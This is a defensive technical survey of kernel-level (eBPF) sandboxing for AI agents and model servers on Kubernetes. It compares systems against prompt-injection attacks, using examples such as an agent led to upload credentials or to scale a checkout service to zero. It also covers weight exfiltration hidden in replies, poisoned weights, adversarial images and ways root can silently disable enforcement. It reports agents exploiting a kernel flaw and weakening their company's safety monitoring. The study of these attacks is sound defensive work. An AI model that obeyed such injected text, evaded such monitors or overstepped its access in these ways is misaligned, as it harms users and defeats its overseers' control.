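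1. Argus copies the agent's messages to its model just before encryption and looks for the user's request. It accepts text as a request only if the same text arrived through the user's own channel, such as the terminal. Text from a web page therefore can't pass as a request.
2. A language model lists the files and hosts that the request names, and what the user wants done with each. Argus discards any entry that the user's exact words don't support. The agent may also edit its working directory and contact sites that the operator has approved.
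3. eBPF programs check the agent and every process that descends from it. Reading files and working inside the project go ahead at once. If a process tries to send data or change files elsewhere without permission, Argus pauses it before the operation takes effect.
4. A program outside the kernel compares the operation with the permissions in more detail. If that doesn't settle the matter, another language model judges whether the operation fits the request. It must be at least 70% confident to approve.
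5. If the answer is no, Argus kills the paused process and its descendants. The agent keeps running, sees that its command failed and can try another approach. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

In the credentials example, `cat` can read the file, but Argus marks both `cat` and `curl` as having handled sensitive data. It then pauses `curl` when it tries to connect. The request to fix a test doesn't mention the outside host and has nothing to do with uploading credentials, so Argus kills `curl`, leaving the earlier work on the test intact.

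Because the paused operation hasn't happened yet, killing the process doesn't leave the damage that Haesbaert found with ordinary kill signals. Argus makes the LSM hook return a special code so that the kernel repeats the system call if the process resumes.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, using real shell commands and four models. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

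| Model | Successful attacks without Argus | Successful attacks with Argus | Attacks stopped with Argus | False alarms on harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 72.1% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 63.1% | 27.9% |

With Argus running, the agents still completed 96.8% to 98.4% of their tasks. On average, 74.1% of attacks failed, but this includes attacks that the model ignored on its own. Argus lowered the attack success rate by an average of 28.6 percentage points. In relative terms, it cut successful attacks by about 60% for GPT-5.1, 50% for Sonnet and 35% for GLM. It eliminated them for Opus, which had resisted most of them without Argus.

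The totals in the table don't all cover the same attacks. The detailed results suggest that most leave out one group of 15, while GPT-5.1's result with Argus includes it. Without that group, the share of attacks stopped for GPT-5.1 would be about 56% instead of 61.1%.

Argus was most effective against attacks that involved clearly unusual operations, such as running an attacker's command, and less effective when the attack resembled the task. When the malicious text was in files, search results or web pages, it stopped only 20% to 46.7% of attacks on the three models other than Opus. When the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, it stopped 6.7% of attacks on GPT-5.1, which is unsurprising because Argus takes its limits from that request.

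A further six scenarios used adaptive attacks, designed with Argus's rules in mind. With Argus, the share of attacks stopped rose from 50% to 100% for Opus, fell from 66.7% to 50% for Sonnet, and stayed at 50% for GPT-5.1 and GLM. Six scenarios are too few to measure the difference precisely, but there is no sign that Argus helped any model except Opus.

### A boundary that a person approves

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) leaves the user's intentions out of the kernel's decision and has a person choose one of three settings for each listed file or directory. The `allow` setting adds no restriction, and `deny` blocks access. `no_egress` lets the agent use the data locally but bars any process that may have received it from sending anything over the network. A model may suggest the settings, but a person must confirm each one before the task starts.

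`no_egress` would block the upload of the credentials however the injected text was worded. ContractWarden checks each attempt to send data as well as each new connection, so the rule also covers connections that were already open when the process read the file.

Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. The tests used programs with known behaviour rather than an AI agent, so they show that the kernel enforces the settings as designed, but not how often a person would choose the right settings or how much useful work an agent could still do.

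ActPlane passed nine of the same 19 tests, in one run each. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the tests follow ContractWarden's goals and leave out ActPlane's rules about the order of events. On programs that do little except open and read files, ContractWarden added 12–13% to the running time in a virtual machine and 36–62% on a physical one. ActPlane added 33–61% in the virtual machine and 137–179% on the physical one. These ActPlane figures are far higher than those from its own evaluation, probably because the test programs spend nearly all their time on file operations that both tools check, whereas compiling a kernel also involves a lot of computation that neither tool checks.

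The `no_egress` setting could be too strict for many agents. It has no exceptions for approved destinations, and a process can't remove its own restriction. When `cat` returns its output to the agent, the agent acquires the restriction too. If the agent's model runs on another machine, the agent would then probably lose contact with the model and be unable to continue.

### Waiting for more evidence

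An operation can look harmless until something else happens. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide while setting up a project. The guide tells it to install a script that Git, a program for tracking changes to code, will run before each commit. Many projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would block ordinary work.

Kairos, from October 2026, puts the script in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its work, the script runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The operator's policy blocks the transfer, which gives Kairos good evidence for discarding the script as well.

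One system restrains a manipulated agent without eBPF. The agent runs in a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, and its file changes and network traffic pass through a monitor outside the microVM. The policy approves an operation directly if its destination or command comes from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to receive the data. A language model or a person decides the doubtful cases.

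Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injected instructions in simulated applications such as banking. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without Kairos. A stricter version that refused every doubtful operation, instead of delaying the decision, was about as secure, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. In a separate test with another model, an attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded in 8.8% of attacks, compared with 52.4% without any defence.

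These results may overstate how well Kairos would perform in practice. The benchmark's tools were simulated, so an adapter gave Kairos the name and arguments of each tool call. At a real microVM boundary, Kairos would observe only file operations and network requests.

FLOWSH also keeps a command's file changes in a separate layer until it has checked the labels. eBPF programs record which files the command opens. FLOWSH has to check a network request before sending it, because nobody can take the data back. It asks the user only when the labels indicate a possible violation.

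Users may review permission requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. FLOWSH made 5.8 times fewer requests per completed office task, and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks, than a permissive sandbox that requested approval for everything it couldn't guarantee to be safe. The agent's completion rate with FLOWSH was 7.9 percentage points lower on the office tasks and 9.7 points lower on the command-line tasks. With approvals turned off, none of the 19 attack cases succeeded.

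### Who writes the policy

| System | Who sets the limits | Main weakness of that choice |
|---|---|---|
| BPFence | The operator | Has to foresee the harmful sequence |
| ActPlane | The agent, within rules fixed before it starts | Injected text can influence the agent's own rules |
| Argus | Software that reads the user's request, plus the operator's list of approved sites | A language model has to judge whatever the request doesn't mention |
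| ContractWarden | A person, who confirms a setting for each listed file | Unlisted files have no protection |
| Kairos | The operator, with a language model or person for doubtful cases | The language model reads the attacker's text |
| FLOWSH | Whoever configures the labels, with a user for exceptions | Wrong labels or careless approval |

The agent has the most information about the project, but it is also the part of the system that an attacker manipulates. People are harder to manipulate through injected text, but they rarely know every file a task needs and soon tire of questions. Although the user's request is short and comes from a trusted source, it omits nearly all the intermediate steps the agent must take, so Argus needs a language model to fill them in.

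These approaches can work together. A person could choose the few rules that should hold for every task, such as which credentials must never leave the machine, and load them before the agent starts. Software that reads the request could then narrow the agent's other permissions. If that software made a mistake, the person's rules would still apply.

### What a missed attack means

Argus's 74.1% is an average that depends on the mix of attacks the benchmark's designers included. A real attacker can choose which weakness to target and keep using the kind of attack that works, so the figure doesn't measure the chance of surviving a determined attack. A policy that stopped 74% of an agent's honest mistakes would still greatly reduce the damage they do.

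A `no_egress` rule doesn't rely on a model's judgement, so rewording the injected text makes no difference within the files and channels the rule covers. An operator who can't tolerate a leak of a particular secret should protect it with such a rule or keep it out of the agent's reach. Argus and ActPlane can then reduce the number of less serious incidents.

False alarms also affect security, because operators may switch off a tool that interrupts too much legitimate work. Argus raised false alarms in 27.9% of harmless runs with GLM-5.2 but in none with GPT-5.1, so operators should test the exact model they plan to use.

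### From one machine to a Kubernetes cluster

Zheng, Kashyap, Cui and their colleagues all ran their tests on single Linux machines. Their kernel mechanisms should also work for an agent in an ordinary pod if its shell and tools run there too, because LSM hooks also apply to processes in containers. One policy Galletta tested stopped data from passing between containers through the node's file system.

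Labels don't follow data to another node, because the maps that hold them belong to one kernel. Even on a single node, Argus tracks only the processes that descend from one agent. If that agent passes a secret to a second agent in another pod, Argus can't connect the two agents' actions. Galletta leaves enforcement across a cluster to future work.

Many agents on Kubernetes call tools that run in other pods. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design in which the agent sends each tool request to a gateway, and only the tools hold credentials. Suppose a line in a log tells the agent to shut down a shop's checkout service by scaling it to zero copies. If the agent complies, the kernel on its node would handle only an ordinary connection to the gateway. The gateway can read the request and reject it, and the Kubernetes API server can reject it if the gateway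 doesn't. For agents like this, checks on the arguments of tool calls matter more than kernel rules on the agent's pod. Podala Narasimha hasn't measured how well the design works.

The same design runs code written by the agent in a stronger sandbox, such as gVisor, which handles the code's system calls in an ordinary program outside the node's kernel. It also includes a Tetragon rule that kills any sandboxed process that opens a service-account token. With gVisor, that operation may never reach the node's kernel in a form that the rule matches. An operator would have to test the rule in the sandbox or rely on the design's other precaution of mounting no token there.

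Argus would need changes to support an agent that serves several people. It ties permissions to the agent's main process and adds to them with each new request, so one user's request could authorise an operation during another user's task. Starting a separate pod for each session would avoid this. Argus would also need to receive the user's request through a channel it can verify, since people seldom type into a pod's terminal.

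## What harm remains possible when the policy is enforced perfectly?

Even if the allowlist for the example vLLM server is correct, KubeArmor enforces every rule, and the Linux kernel and GPU driver have no flaws, an attacker can still do anything the policy permits. *KubeFence* (2025), a paper about protecting the Kubernetes API, notes that malicious behaviour can escape system-call policies by abusing privileges the application already has. A model server needs few privileges, but they are valuable because the server reads the weights, holds users' questions and writes the answers.

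### Code inside the permitted interpreter

In October 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws in the PHP interpreter, together called PHP2Shell, that let attackers run their own code on web servers. Čermák (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, shows what an allowlist can do after such a break-in, using Runtime Enforcer, a Kubewarden tool that limits which programs a container may launch. His deliberately vulnerable web page accepts either a shell command or PHP code. The allowlist can block a shell command because running one requires a new program. PHP code runs in the process already serving the page, and Čermák acknowledges that Runtime Enforcer can't prevent this.

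A rule that permits an interpreter such as Python also permits any script someone gives it. Python's standard library can read files, open connections and compress data, so an intruder inside the vLLM server process rarely needs a shell or `curl`. The kernel attributes the intruder's file accesses to vLLM because both run in the same process.

Operators can reduce this risk by splitting the server into smaller processes with different permissions. The 2026 attack on vLLM used a malicious video to exploit the image-decoding code. If a separate container decoded images and returned only pixels, an attacker who exploited the decoder would find no weights, credentials or conversations there. A pod without network access could also load an old pickle model once and save it as safetensors, so the serving process never executes the pickle file's instructions. Malicious code in the pickle file could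 still alter the weights during conversion.

Separate containers work better here than separate processes in one container, because KubeArmor identifies a program by its path and two Python processes would share the same path. However, splitting a server usually means changing code that the operator didn't write. The process that runs the model must also hold the weights and the users' text in readable form, so a flaw in that process exposes both.

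### Data leaving in a reply

The example network policy stops the server from opening outside connections, but the server still has to answer requests. An attacker who controls the server's code can pose as an ordinary customer, send a question and receive stolen data in the reply. The kernel handles this reply like any other, as bytes written to a connection that the gateway opened.

The harm an attacker can do by sending data out in permitted replies depends on the size of the data. A password fits in one reply, but the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the gateway cuts off replies at 40 kilobytes, or roughly 10,000 tokens of English, the attacker needs about 3.5 million replies to send the weights. Without such a limit, the attacker's code could send them as fast as the network allows, because it doesn't need the model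 to generate the output.

A gateway can also reject replies that don't look like ordinary text, but an attacker can hide data in text that reads normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) therefore describes a way to check whether the model produced the reply. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. A separate verification server runs the model over the finished reply and calculates how likely the model was to choose each token with that seed. The server has to tolerate small differences because repeating the same run on a GPU doesn't always give identical results. Checking a reply takes less GPU time than generating it, since the server can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time.

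On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the check limited attackers to less than 0.5% of the replies' capacity for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the check would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from one day to more than 200 if the service sends out about one terabyte a day.

The remaining capacity is still enough for a short secret. At 0.5%, a 50-character API key would fit in about 10,000 characters of replies. The verification server also needs its own copy of the weights, on a machine the attacker can't reach. The check accepts anything the model itself would write, so it doesn't block an answer when injected text causes the model to include a confidential document.

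### Wrong answers, altered inputs and poisoned weights

A server can cause harm even when its code is intact. CNCF's *LLMs on Kubernetes Part 1* (2026) describes a user who asks for an example configuration file and receives one that contains an API key. This can happen if someone has left a real key in the model's system prompt or in an internal document it can read. The server could also send a user an invented refund policy or dangerous medical advice. The kernel delivers these replies because it cannot tell whether they are true or harmful.

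An attacker can also cause a wrong answer by altering the input. AccuKnox's example of a handwritten 2 that a model reads as a 5 uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker calculates how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error:

```text
altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error
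                                 with respect to the image)
```

AccuKnox admits that container security doesn't stop attacks that use altered images, yet it lists them among the attacks that ModelArmor protects against. The remedies it names, such as input validation and red teaming, aren't kernel rules, so any benefit comes from parts of the product other than the KubeArmor sandbox. AccuKnox gives no figures for how many altered images these parts catch. A basic check of image size and pixel values would accept the altered 2, because every pixel still has a valid value.

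*2. Input threats*, guidance from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends restricting who can query a model and how often, looking for unusual inputs, and hiding the model's confidence scores, which many attacks rely on. These controls help much less against an attacker who has the same model or a similar one and can prepare the attack image elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but if the model is private, a kernel policy helps indirectly by making its weights harder to steal.

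Poisoned weights are even harder to deal with. A coding model might write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a particular company, while the server makes its usual system calls and the GPU multiplies arrays of the usual size. If a hidden trigger makes an agent try to launch a forbidden program, a sandbox can block the program, but it can't prevent harm that is in the answer itself.

CNCF says a gateway can't solve this problem either. It recommends checking who published a model, verifying that nobody has tampered with it, and pinning the exact version, because a name such as `llama3.2:latest` may refer to different weights next month. These measures protect against later substitution but don't reveal poisoning by the publisher, and a model fine-tuned to misbehave may still score well on benchmarks.

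### Gateways that read prompts and replies

An AI gateway is a program between users and the model that can block or change what passes through it. Unlike an ordinary reverse proxy, it examines the content of prompts, replies and tool requests. CNCF names LiteLLM, Kong AI Gateway, Portkey and kgateway as examples. Song and Wang (2026), two software engineers writing for Google Cloud, argue that operators should check both inputs and outputs because traditional firewalls can't catch prompt injection and relying on the model to refuse isn't enough.

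Some checks on requests could run in the kernel. *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (Brandner, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents Beeline, which turns rules about web requests into eBPF programs. It can handle encrypted traffic, and it passes the few rules it can't enforce to an ordinary proxy. Beeline cut the median delay of realistic applications by up to a factor of six, compared with systems that send all traffic between services through proxies. A tool like this might block requests to vLLM's `/pause` path before they reach the server, since matching a path only requires comparing text. But judging whether a prompt is an attack often takes another language model, which is far too large for an eBPF program.

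In the conference talk *Enchant Your AI and APIs with eBPF Magic*, Finneran demonstrates a gateway in which an eBPF program redirects an application's connections to a proxy outside the kernel, and the proxy reads and edits the messages. The application doesn't need to be changed or restarted. In the demonstration, the proxy replaced the model the application had requested, rewrote the prompt and blocked any reply that mentioned rabbits.

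Keyword rules such as the rabbit filter block harmless replies that contain the word and miss harmful ones that don't. A language model can judge meaning better, but it makes mistakes and may also be manipulated by the text it inspects. The gateway handles every user's conversation in readable form, so it needs a least-privilege policy as much as the model server does. Finneran presents his gateway as a proof of concept.

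### Valid requests to remote tools

Ableidinger (2026), in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, warns that one faulty permission or prompt injection may be enough to cause a security incident when an agent is connected to GitHub, Slack or a cloud provider. When such an agent deletes a repository, the kernel on its node handles only an encrypted message to a permitted address. The deletion happens on someone else's machine, using valid credentials.

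The service that receives a request can check its contents. In the earlier example, a log entry contained an instruction for an agent to scale a shop's checkout service to zero copies. A Kubernetes Role can permit or forbid scaling but can't restrict the number of copies. Podala Narasimha adds an admission policy, a rule that the Kubernetes API server applies to the contents of each request, to refuse any request from an agent for zero copies. The rule applies even if the agent uses a stolen token to bypass the tool gateway. But it tests only whether the number is greater than zero, so the agent could still cut twenty copies to one and overload the service. People who write such rules have to anticipate which values would be harmful.

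Podala Narasimha also recommends that an agent present the authority of the user it is working for as well as its own. The tool then permits only what both the user and the agent are allowed to do, which prevents an employee from using the agent to read records they couldn't open themselves. This doesn't help if injected text makes the agent misuse access that the user has.

A broader rule is to avoid combining untrusted text, sensitive access and outside communication in one session unless a person approves. For instance, an agent that reads public web pages could work without access to customer records. The rule restricts some useful jobs, such as answering customers' emails, that need all three.

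### GPU work and wasted capacity

An intruder inside the server process could use the GPU to mine cryptocurrency or train their own model. The policy can't block this, because vLLM needs the same GPU access. *gpu_ext* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the GPU as a black box to eBPF programs on the host, which can trace commands to the driver but can't observe how the work runs inside the device.

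The gpu_ext system adds hooks to NVIDIA's open-source driver and inserts eBPF code into the programs that run on the GPU. This required a stricter verifier because the inserted code must keep each group of 32 GPU threads on the same path, and an endless loop could halt the whole device. The system's policies are meant to improve performance, not security. They control where data is kept and which work runs next, and they raised throughput by up to 4.8 times in tests.

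*The Fabric Is the Cluster Driver* (2026) extends the idea to the connections between GPUs and other devices. It also ties memory regions and queues of work to individual tenants, which is closer to access control. But a boundary between tenants wouldn't reveal that one tenant's model server had started mining cryptocurrency.

For now, an operator can compare GPU utilization with the number of tokens the server produces. A GPU that stays busy all night while few requests arrive deserves investigation. Because normal load varies, a smaller theft of GPU time could go unnoticed.

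Users can also waste capacity without breaking in. Finneran describes someone who asked Chipotle's chatbot for a burrito and some Python code, and got help with both. His own company's website had the same fault until the company fixed it. Without a token limit, a user could make a model generate enough text to slow the service for everyone or run up a large bill.

Kernel policies can catch some kinds of overuse. One of Galletta's policies raises an alert if a process copies itself more than 100 times in a second or opens more than 50 new connections in ten seconds. But a request for a very long answer meets neither condition, and Kubernetes' limits on processor time and memory don't count tokens.

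A gateway can limit how many requests each user makes. Google Cloud's GKE Inference Gateway, for example, can do this and also look for signs of cost abuse. Per-user limits depend on controlling who gets an account, since a person with ten accounts gets ten allowances. A cap on reply length applies to everyone, but Finneran warns that replies that reach the cap may be incomplete or inaccurate.

### What the policy still prevents

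An intruder who can do all this is still worse off than one in an ordinary pod. *Runtime Enforcer 0.11 Release* (Castelli, 2026) reports that the standard image for version 1.27 of the web server nginx contains 504 executables, though a container usually runs only a few of them. The example policy for vLLM permits two. Attack scripts that begin with a shell or a download tool therefore fail, and the intruder has to write an attack that runs entirely in Python. These counts overstate the protection, however, because the Python interpreter can do much of what the blocked programs did.

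A policy can also block the later steps of an attack that begins with an unknown flaw. Galletta's rules describe what intruders do after breaking in, so one rule may stop attacks that exploit several flaws. For example, after a shell has started, one policy kills a process that tries to write to `/etc/passwd` or run the program scheduler `crontab`, both of which intruders use to keep their access. The example vLLM server never starts a shell, but such a rule could suit a coding agent's pod, where the operator has to permit shells.

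Tests of research tools support this, within limits. Ghimire and colleagues report that their tool blocked reverse shells, container escapes and capability abuse in case studies. *OAMAC* (Mohammed and Orak, 2026) used BPF-LSM to restrict attackers who had already become root through a remote login. Its prototype records whether each process descends from a local login, a remote login or a background service, and can deny processes from remote logins access to sensitive kernel settings. It restricted common actions of remote attackers while local administrators could work normally, but it was designed for whole machines, not containers. Both tests used attack steps chosen in advance, so they don't measure how much an intruder who adapted to the policy could still steal.

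The policy also makes some intrusions easier to notice. A vLLM server with a prepared cache does not need to start a shell, so even one refused attempt is worth investigating. An intruder can avoid such alerts by using only the channels the policy permits. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who leaks weights slowly enough to avoid detection may need months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value. But an intruder can do damage with a stolen password immediately, so it is better to keep passwords out of the server's pod.

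## What if the kernel or the enforcement tool is itself attacked?

KubeArmor's eBPF programs, the maps that hold its rules and the LSM hooks that call those programs are all in the node's kernel memory. An intruder who takes control of that kernel can change any of them, and the example policy then no longer protects anything on the node.

Anderson wanted a checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to verify. eBPF enforcement partly meets the first two requirements. A process in an ordinary container can't edit KubeArmor's maps or detach its programs, because it lacks the necessary capabilities, but root on the node can do both. KubeArmor also isn't invoked for every operation, because some system calls have no LSM hook and it attaches programs to only some of the hooks that exist.

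eBPF enforcement doesn't meet the third demand. KubeArmor's own programs are short, but they depend on the verifier, the just-in-time compiler and the rest of the kernel. Fournier, in *Hardening eBPF for runtime security*, which describes five years of building an eBPF security product at the monitoring company Datadog, points to a series of verifier flaws that attackers could use against the kernel.

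### Can a kernel police itself?

When Isovalent presented Tetragon in May 2022, it showed the tool killing an exploit that had just gained extra privileges through a kernel flaw. Wieczorkiewicz and Spengler (2022), in *Tetragone*, argued that this was too late because, by the time Tetragon reacted, the exploit could run its own code in the kernel and change any kernel memory. Tetragon could therefore kill the exploit only if the exploit's author had taken no precautions. About two hours after getting Tetragon working, they had a version of the exploit that it didn't stop.

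Wieczorkiewicz and Spengler base their argument on two principles. A component can reliably police only software with fewer privileges than its own, and it can't police itself once an attacker controls it. Isovalent's chief technology officer complained that they hadn't published the policy they tested. That is a fair objection to the test, but it doesn't affect the principles, which apply equally to KubeArmor, AppArmor and SELinux. Wieczorkiewicz and Spengler wrote for grsecurity, a company that sells a hardened version of the Linux kernel, so they too had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

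Vendors of kernel enforcement argue that a workload can't interfere with a control that runs in the kernel. If a Python library inside vLLM checked file accesses, an intruder's code in the same process could disable the check. The same code couldn't disable an LSM hook, because it can't access the kernel's memory.

The vendors are right as long as the intruder has no working exploit for the kernel or a driver that runs in it. Once the intruder has used one, grsecurity's argument applies. An operator therefore needs to know how likely intruders are to have such an exploit, and whether a policy can keep them from reaching the flaw it targets.

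A policy can help with the second of these. Wieczorkiewicz and Spengler accept that Tetragon could keep programs away from kernel interfaces they don't need, or block access to a known flaw. In the example pod, the seccomp filter and the dropped capabilities provide most of this protection. KubeArmor also prevents an intruder from launching an exploit as a separate program, but not from running one inside the Python interpreter.

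### How often the kernel has serious flaws

The number of catalogued kernel flaws has risen steeply. TechSpot (2026) reports about 500 for each release from Linux 6.9 to 6.19, around 1,000 from 7.0 onwards and more than 1,500 for 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent ones. In July 2026 the kernel's maintainers published 432 flaws in about 31 hours.

These counts are a poor measure of danger. The kernel's maintainers assign a CVE number to nearly every bug fix they identify, because they consider that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable. In the Openwall mailing-list thread *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026), one contributor suggested that the batch might contain a single security problem and hundreds of trivial corrections.

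In October 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased cybersecurity model on the Linux kernel's source code. Some agents chose promising parts of the code, others looked for mistakes there, and others tried to reproduce and then exploit each suspected flaw in a virtual machine running a standard Linux distribution with its protections on. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports working exploits for 948 flaws that let a user with limited access become root, at a cost of $1.2 million.

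Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) compares this result with a July run in which GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 such flaws for $513,690. The cost per flaw fell from about $3,100 to $1,279 in three months, although developers had spent those months fixing the kernel. Running a pod with a system-call filter and no capabilities should prevent an intruder from using some of the 948 exploits, but we can't tell how many from the total.

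When the ten-day run ended, the kernel already had fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, another 43 had patches in preparation, and developers were publicly discussing 299. At least 545 were in none of these groups. OpenAI's agents had drafted patches for every flaw, but people still had to review the patches.

Other discoveries from 2026 show what one such flaw can do:

- GhostLock had been in the kernel since 2011 when a security company's AI platform found it. Whittaker (2026), in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, reports that it gave an ordinary user root access in about five seconds, with a success rate of 97%, and that it could also let an attacker escape from a container. The flaw was in the code for futexes, which threads use to wait for one another. vLLM's threads need futexes too, so an operator couldn't simply block the system call.
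- AI-assisted research also found a flaw in the kernel's network scheduling code that could lead to root access, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*.
- Anthropic exploited a flaw in the kernel's TCP code to run commands as root on servers that used MPTCP, an extension that spreads one connection over several network paths. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported in October that Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had no fix yet.

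*OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (Kovacs, August 2026) reports that AI agents used a kernel flaw to gain extra privileges at OpenAI. Operators of capable agents therefore can't assume that only a skilled human intruder would try this.

AI has helped researchers find kernel bugs faster, and the kernel's developers have struggled to keep up. According to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days*, reports to the kernel's private security list rose over two years from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Many reports were duplicates, because researchers using the same tools found the same bugs, often on the same day.

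The developers now treat a bug found with AI as already public, which is sensible because attackers can use AI to find it too. This leaves operators less time to update. A new kernel usually requires a restart, so operators need enough spare GPU capacity to restart nodes a few at a time. In the long run, the kernel may become safer as developers fix old flaws, but only for operators who install the fixes.

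### Flaws in GPU drivers and container runtimes

A model server must be able to send commands to NVIDIA's driver, which runs partly inside the kernel, and KubeArmor doesn't check those commands. If the driver mishandles one of them, the intruder may gain control of the kernel through access the server needs. Updating the driver is the main defence on a shared kernel.

The container runtime is also exposed while it sets up a container, when it runs as root on the node and isn't restricted by the pod's KubeArmor policy. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, had at least two serious flaws in 2025. One, from February, let attackers bypass an incomplete fix for an earlier flaw. The other, which Wiz disclosed in July as NVIDIAScape, had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and let a malicious container image take over the node. In November 2025, the maintainers of runc,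 the program most runtimes use to start containers, fixed three flaws that could also lead to a container escape.

An operator can reduce this risk by updating these programs as promptly as they update the kernel and by letting the cluster run only images from trusted builders. A stricter policy for the running server wouldn't help, because the attack can succeed before the server starts.

### Gaps in time and coverage

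Code that runs in a new container before KubeArmor's daemon has written the container's rules may escape the policy. Code in a malicious pickle file could run this early because it executes as the model loads.

One remedy is to delay starting the server until the policy takes effect. The following Python script, an untested illustration for the example pod, tries to open a harmless file that the operator has added to the image outside the allowlist's paths. It starts vLLM only after the kernel blocks the attempt.

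```python
import os, time

while True:
    try:
        open("/run/policy-check").close()
    except PermissionError:
        break                 # the policy is active
    time.sleep(1)

os.execv("/usr/local/bin/vllm", ["vllm", "serve", "/models/chat"])
```

The file must exist and be readable under ordinary permissions, or the test proves nothing. If the policy never loads, the server never starts, which only some operators will prefer to an unprotected server. A similar gap occurs when Kubernetes places a pod on a new node before KubeArmor is ready there. An operator can prevent this with a taint, a mark on the node that keeps ordinary pods away until it is removed.

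A stopped daemon causes a longer gap. If KubeArmor's eBPF programs remain in the kernel, containers that already have rules should stay protected, but new containers won't get rules. If the programs are removed with the daemon, every container on the node loses its protection. An operator can find out which happens by stopping the daemon on a test node and trying a forbidden operation in an existing pod, then in a new one.

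Datadog found that an eBPF tool can also fail while it appears to be running. According to Fournier, a program that works on one kernel may not load on another if developers have renamed the function it attaches to or the compiler has merged that function into another. A program attached to a kernel module disappears when an administrator reloads the module. Some types of program may miss events under heavy load. LSM hooks avoid many of these problems because they are defined points in the kernel, but Datadog's other hooks lack that advantage.

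Fournier's team responded by requiring Workload Protection, Datadog's product, to attach a minimum set of eBPF programs before it starts. If it can't, it doesn't run and reports why. The product also tests itself at start-up and reports the results to Datadog, so a customer can see which protections work on each machine. An operator can do something similar for KubeArmor by regularly attempting a forbidden operation in a test pod on every node and raising an alarm if it succeeds.

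Maps can also fail, because developers must set a maximum size for most of them and a full map accepts no new entries. The NSA tutorial reproduces KubeArmor code from October 2025 in which the outer map has room for 256 containers. A GPU node running a few model servers will never reach this limit, but a large node with hundreds of short-lived agent containers might, and the containers beyond the limit would probably have no rules.

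Two eBPF tools can also interfere with each other. In 2022, Datadog's agent and the networking project Cilium both attached programs to pods' network traffic. Datadog's agent sometimes started first and took an identifier that Cilium was designed to use. When Cilium replaced Datadog's filter, the agent's clean-up code handled the change incorrectly and deleted Cilium's filters, which cut pods off from the network. Datadog now gives its filters a lower priority and deletes less during clean-up. An operator who combines KubeArmor with Falco, Tetragon or Nirmata Runtime should test the whole combination under load, even if each tool works alone.

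### Protecting the enforcement tool

The simplest way to protect KubeArmor is to let few people and programs change it. Some of that access is through Kubernetes, where anyone who can delete a KubeArmor policy, change a namespace's posture or remove a pod's label can switch off enforcement without exploiting any flaw. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission to do so. An agent that manages a cluster should therefore have no rights over the policies that confine it.

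On the node, an operator should restrict who can load eBPF programs. Most distributions already prevent unprivileged users from doing so. The main exception is privileged containers, which Kubernetes' Baseline standard forbids, though security and networking tools often need an exemption. Fournier adds that kernel lockdown, a mode that limits even root's power over the running kernel, blocks an eBPF function that can overwrite another program's memory. Datadog's product also records every eBPF program loaded and every map accessed by one, because Fournier's team showed in 2021 that an attacker could build a capable hidden backdoor from eBPF programs alone.

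Microsoft has proposed Hornet, a security module that would check a signature on each eBPF program before it loads, much as Linux can already do for kernel modules. This would stop an intruder with administrator rights from loading their own program. It wouldn't by itself protect KubeArmor's rules, because KubeArmor stores them in eBPF maps, which its daemon has to change whenever a container starts.

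The NSA built SeaBee to protect eBPF tools from attackers who have root privileges. In SeaBee's tutorial, a user with root on the node removes a KubeArmor rule from the kernel. KubeArmor still lists the policy as loaded, but the forbidden program runs. The NSA argues that most eBPF tools have this weakness because their developers didn't plan for an attacker who is already root. AppArmor and SELinux are harder to undermine silently. Root can change their policies, but the kernel logs each change and doesn't expose their internal data in the same way.

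SeaBee is itself an eBPF tool. It reads a signed policy that lists the programs belonging to the tool it protects, and blocks other programs from accessing that tool's maps. It can also protect the tool's files and stop other processes from inspecting or changing the tool's memory. With SeaBee running, the attempt to tamper with KubeArmor's rules failed.

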